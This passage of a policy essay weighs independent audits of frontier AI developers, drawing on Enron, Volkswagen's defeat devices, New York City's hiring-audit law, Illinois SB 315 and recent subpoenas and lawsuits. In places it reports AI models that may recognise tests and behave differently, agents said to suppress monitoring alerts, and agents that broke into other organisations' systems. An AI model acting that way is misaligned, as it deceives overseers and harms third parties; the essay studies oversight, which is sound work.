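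Lenders also have advantages that readers of an AI audit lack. Accountants work to agreed rules, a loan is either repaid or not, and a bank that trusts bad accounts loses its own money. Banks can use the results of thousands of loans to learn how useful an audit is. A reader of AI audits has a handful of reports from very different engagements, and much of the harm from a mistaken report could fall on people who never read it.

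### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. It had used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts each year.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had much deeper access than any AI evaluator has been given. Its staff worked permanently in Enron's offices, and the firm had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had still withheld an important agreement about one of the partnerships. But Andersen's senior partners knew Enron's accounting was risky when they discussed in February 2001 whether to keep it as a client, and they decided to keep it. Andersen also removed Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, from Enron's work after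 he objected to some of Enron's methods and the company complained.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. At the February meeting, the partners noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived without Enron. The Houston partners on the account had much more to lose, and the same may be true of the people who run Accenture's Claude business.

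One company's collapse can't show how common this is, but research on credit rating agencies suggests a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the rated companies paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a body to inspect and discipline audit firms. But companies continued to hire and pay their auditors. Congress also did not adopt a proposal to make companies change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the US markets regulator supported it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar oversight body for AI, an "auditor of auditors"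 with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

The danger of depending on a client also applies directly to AI audits, because it can arise whatever standards or evidence an auditor uses. The methods for correcting a bad audit transfer less well to AI. Investigators could work out which of Enron's figures were wrong by checking its accounts against established accounting rules. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice after staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. An AI evaluator who approved a dangerous model could more plausibly argue that other experts would have reached the same conclusion, because the profession has not yet agreed what a competent evaluation must include.

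### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested in a laboratory and turned up the pollution controls. The software used information such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. On the road, the cars released up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

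Making the testers more independent would not have helped. The official laboratories did not need Volkswagen's business, and they measured the exhaust correctly. The mistake was to assume that a car would behave on the road as it did in the test.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference between laboratory and road emissions by attaching portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but their results, published in 2014, showed that one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen then recalled cars for what it described as a repair, but Californian officials tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after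 regulators refused to approve the next year's models without a proper explanation.

Factories in Gujarat could have done something similar without any software. They knew when the auditor would visit, and Duflo and colleagues note that the factories could have run their pollution controls harder that day. The repeat checks were unannounced, so they were a better guide to normal conditions.

AI models that recognise tests create the same gap between test results and real use as Volkswagen's cars did. The gap may be harder to close in AI, because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to cheat, while a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Computer scientists later found Volkswagen's instructions in the engine software, but an auditor with a model's weights has no such readable instructions to look for.

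Testing in normal use carries over only partly to AI models. Anyone can buy a car and drive it on a public road, but outsiders cannot access a model that a developer uses only internally. Auditors would need the developer's logs of real use, or permission to run tests in its real systems without warning the staff or the model. They would also lack a clear legal limit like the one Volkswagen broke. Regulators could refuse approval because exhaust 15 times over the limit was indisputably a violation, and the company later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. A finding that a model misbehaved slightly more often in real use than in tests would be much easier to dispute.

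### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI audit laws for which researchers have collected compliance data. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

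In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The 18 audit reports published by the 391 employers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially help or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify, without having to publish or explain the decision. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that a manager's involvement puts its tool outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Eighteen reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

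Readers therefore can't treat an employer's silence as bad news. The buyer in Grossman's example could treat the seller's silence that way because the buyer knew the seller had a box of apples.

The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

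The law does have a countable outcome, which is the percentage of each group of candidates that the tool selects. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. A dangerous-capability test would have the same weakness if no result required stronger safeguards.

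Uncertainty about which companies are covered should be easier to avoid with frontier AI, because few companies build the most advanced models and most are well known. But it could easily become unclear what is covered within each company if developers decided for themselves which internal models, test versions and major changes needed an audit. Requiring them to list every model they left out, with a reason, would give an auditor something to check.

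## What do laws and public commitments require developers to show outsiders?

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require independent safety audits of AI developers. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. Most other rules for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) require developers to write safety documents, publish parts of them and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the Illinois law adds independent verification to a system that has relied on developers' own documents.

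In the table, "unclear" marks terms that public accounts of the White House Accord leave open.

| Instrument | Records that must exist | Who may see them | Independent auditor | What the developer publishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documents, including test methods and results | European Commission, on request | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions; no outside audit of the company | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
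| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, risk assessments, audit report | The auditor; the state gets a redacted report | Every year from 2028 | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments | The state gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Framework, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
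| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not required | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Unclear | Unclear | Promised, on unclear terms | Unclear | None |

### Testing the model or checking the company

Outsiders test the model under the European rules and check the company under the Illinois law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

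Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", according to a passage quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

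The Code doesn't require an outside audit of the company. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing its risk management and report the results to its board, but can choose whether insiders or outsiders do the work.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the Act's rules on its safety framework (its written procedures for managing catastrophic risks) and its public reports. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

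### What an Illinois auditor could see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. In the invented intrusion test, the auditor would therefore have a strong claim to the risk memo and its drafts. The developer could make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to staff interviews or a working copy of the model, so an auditor who wanted to rerun the 50 tasks might have to argue that the model was reasonably necessary.

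The larger gap is that the Act sets no period for keeping test transcripts or failed runs. It does require the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and to keep anything it redacts for five years. A developer that saved only its final score of 30% could hand over everything it had, and the auditor would still not learn about the 200 disputed runs. The auditor could criticise the missing logs when assessing the company's internal controls, but could not recover them. The European rules narrow the gap a little by requiring a description of test methods and results, though that description can leave out as much as a system card does.

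State officials may also see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes, and it can't remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Even when officials ask for the report, the developer can give them a redacted version. Nobody outside the company except the auditor could then check whether the redactions changed the conclusions. However, the Act exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators presumably expected officials to obtain some.

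The Act bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

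The Act bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't extend this protection to reports made to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that a manager had asked for the score to be recalculated would have to rely on some other law or on the company's goodwill. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff might not want to take that risk.

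### Penalties and incidents

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to have an audit. An AAL-2 audit costs about that much or more, so judging by the fine alone, a developer might be no worse off skipping the first one. The fine can rise to $3 million for later violations, and the bad publicity would probably cost more than either fine. For a large company, the European maximum is far higher, at 3% of annual revenue, or $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

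The duty to report incidents has a high threshold. The Illinois Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but most categories of incident it covers involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, such as one that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted only under the remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met nearly every part of that test. California's definition, which was already in force at the time of the attack, is almost the same.

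### Bills and voluntary promises

Two California bills deal with auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers could volunteer for certification and gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, in those versions, would force a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

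According to DLA Piper (2026), a Democrat and a Republican in Congress have released a draft "Great American AI Act". It would require large developers to hire outside auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has told state officials to study a similar system.

Company leaders signed the White House Accord with President Trump in September 2026. It carries no penalty, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that promises "robust internal controls". OpenAI also reads it as promising independent assessments, and ITPro quotes the company as saying its agreements with four evaluators support that commitment. Each signatory can in effect decide what counts as an assessment. A public promise can still have legal consequences, because consumer-protection law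 generally forbids companies to mislead people about what they do.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

An auditor can correctly report that a developer followed its safety framework even when the developer's model is dangerous. Suppose the framework in the invented intrusion test requires staff to count every run, and doing so gives a result of 30%, below the 50% threshold. If staff also keep all 500 transcripts, collect the required signatures and publish the result on time, a compliance auditor would find no violation.

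A safety auditor then takes the same model, supplies the missing tool, trains it not to refuse and gives it more computing power. The model now completes 70% of the tasks and breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network. The developer kept its promises, but the test it had promised to run was too weak. A developer with a harmless model could also fail a compliance audit by publishing a document late.

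The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance audit. The Act lists subjects that the framework must address, such as how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds. It also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. It's possible to show that a company broke a commitment to act at 50%, but almost impossible to show that it broke a commitment to "consider appropriate safeguards." A company could also raise its threshold from 50% to 60% after a bad result, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days, so critics would at least notice.

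Compliance audits have practical advantages. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as cheap, long-lasting and unlikely to delay a release, while audits of models need scarce specialists and may require tests to be rerun. They consider a combination of audits at every level the most durable option, but also the most expensive. Checking paperwork can also be informative. In Olken's study of Indonesian villages, the auditors' administrative checklist predicted missing money better than their road inspections did. But that checklist came from a government programme, whereas a developer writes its own framework.

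### When the company can't refuse

A developer can refuse an auditor's request, but it has to answer a subpoena or persuade a court to excuse it. In October 2026, Axios' *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed this to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that investigators want records on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plan to send demands to other organisations later. The inquiry also covers other AI developers, and a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states is separately seeking information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

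California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

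The complaint shows that a compulsory inquiry can be much wider than a voluntary one. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to look at anything after 13 July. The complaint covers other incidents, including alleged access to private data on Australian government websites in June. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these reports do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

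Investigations that can compel disclosure don't replace audits, however. Investigators look for broken laws, and a model can be dangerous even if nobody has broken one. They can't obtain transcripts that nobody saved. They may also tell the public nothing for a long time; the FTC, for example, declined to comment further on its inquiry. A company under investigation has good reason to let its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as possible. By contrast, when METR asked Anthropic about training pressure on its models' reasoning, the company looked again and corrected its answer.

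The threat of a lawsuit could also make audits less candid. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also says that the company's "lack of transparency" hides the full extent of its violations. Even if both complaints are fair, another developer's lawyers may conclude that it is safest to write less down, and they may worry that the state could demand an evaluator's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the developer and evaluator agree in advance how to handle such demands.

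Courts can also order changes that an auditor can only recommend. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties could be small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated the 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit, but it might count violations differently. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If he succeeds, OpenAI could face compulsory oversight without a new audit law.

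### Should audits be mandatory?

The best reason to make audits mandatory is that the developers that most need an audit are probably the least likely to volunteer for one. METR's Frontier Risk Report could not cover companies that didn't take part, and nearly all the published reviews of risk reports are about Anthropic. A mandate would also keep rivals from gaining an advantage over a careful developer by skipping the audit and saving time and money. Readers could compare companies more easily if every auditor had to describe its methods, the information it saw and its conflicts of interest, as the Illinois Act requires.

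One state's law may be enough to set a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set one, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. That standard isn't secure, though, because President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

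Cost is a fairly weak objection for companies this large. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company the Illinois Act covers 0.2% of its revenue, and a $4 million audit would cost it 0.8%. Delay and staff time could be a greater burden than the fee, especially if auditors have to rerun tests just before a release. An annual audit would avoid some of that delay but would go out of date quickly, because a developer makes about three major releases a year at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite.

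The shortage of auditors is more serious. If ten developers each needed a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, six people for four months, the work would occupy 20 people full time for a year. Those people would be hard to find because most evaluators are small non-profits, and AI companies want to hire the same specialists. The Illinois Act requires an auditing firm to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. A large accounting firm could perhaps qualify by hiring a few such experts, and then staff its audits mostly with accountants.

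The Illinois Act directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no generally accepted standards for judging whether a frontier model is safe. Auditors may therefore concentrate on what they know how to check, such as whether the developer published its framework and reviewed it within the year. New York City's hiring law shows how little a mandatory audit can achieve when companies decide whether they are covered and officials rarely enforce it. The Illinois Act does not let developers decide whether they are covered, because it sets thresholds for revenue and computing power, but it is too early to judge its enforcement.

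These objections are better reasons to change the audit than to leave it voluntary. Illinois has a year before the first audits are due. It could require developers to keep their test transcripts, protect employees who speak to auditors, and let officials see the full report. It could also require an independent test of each major model, as the European Code generally does. That last change would be the hardest because there is a shortage of auditors, and imposing it too early might lead to many poor tests.
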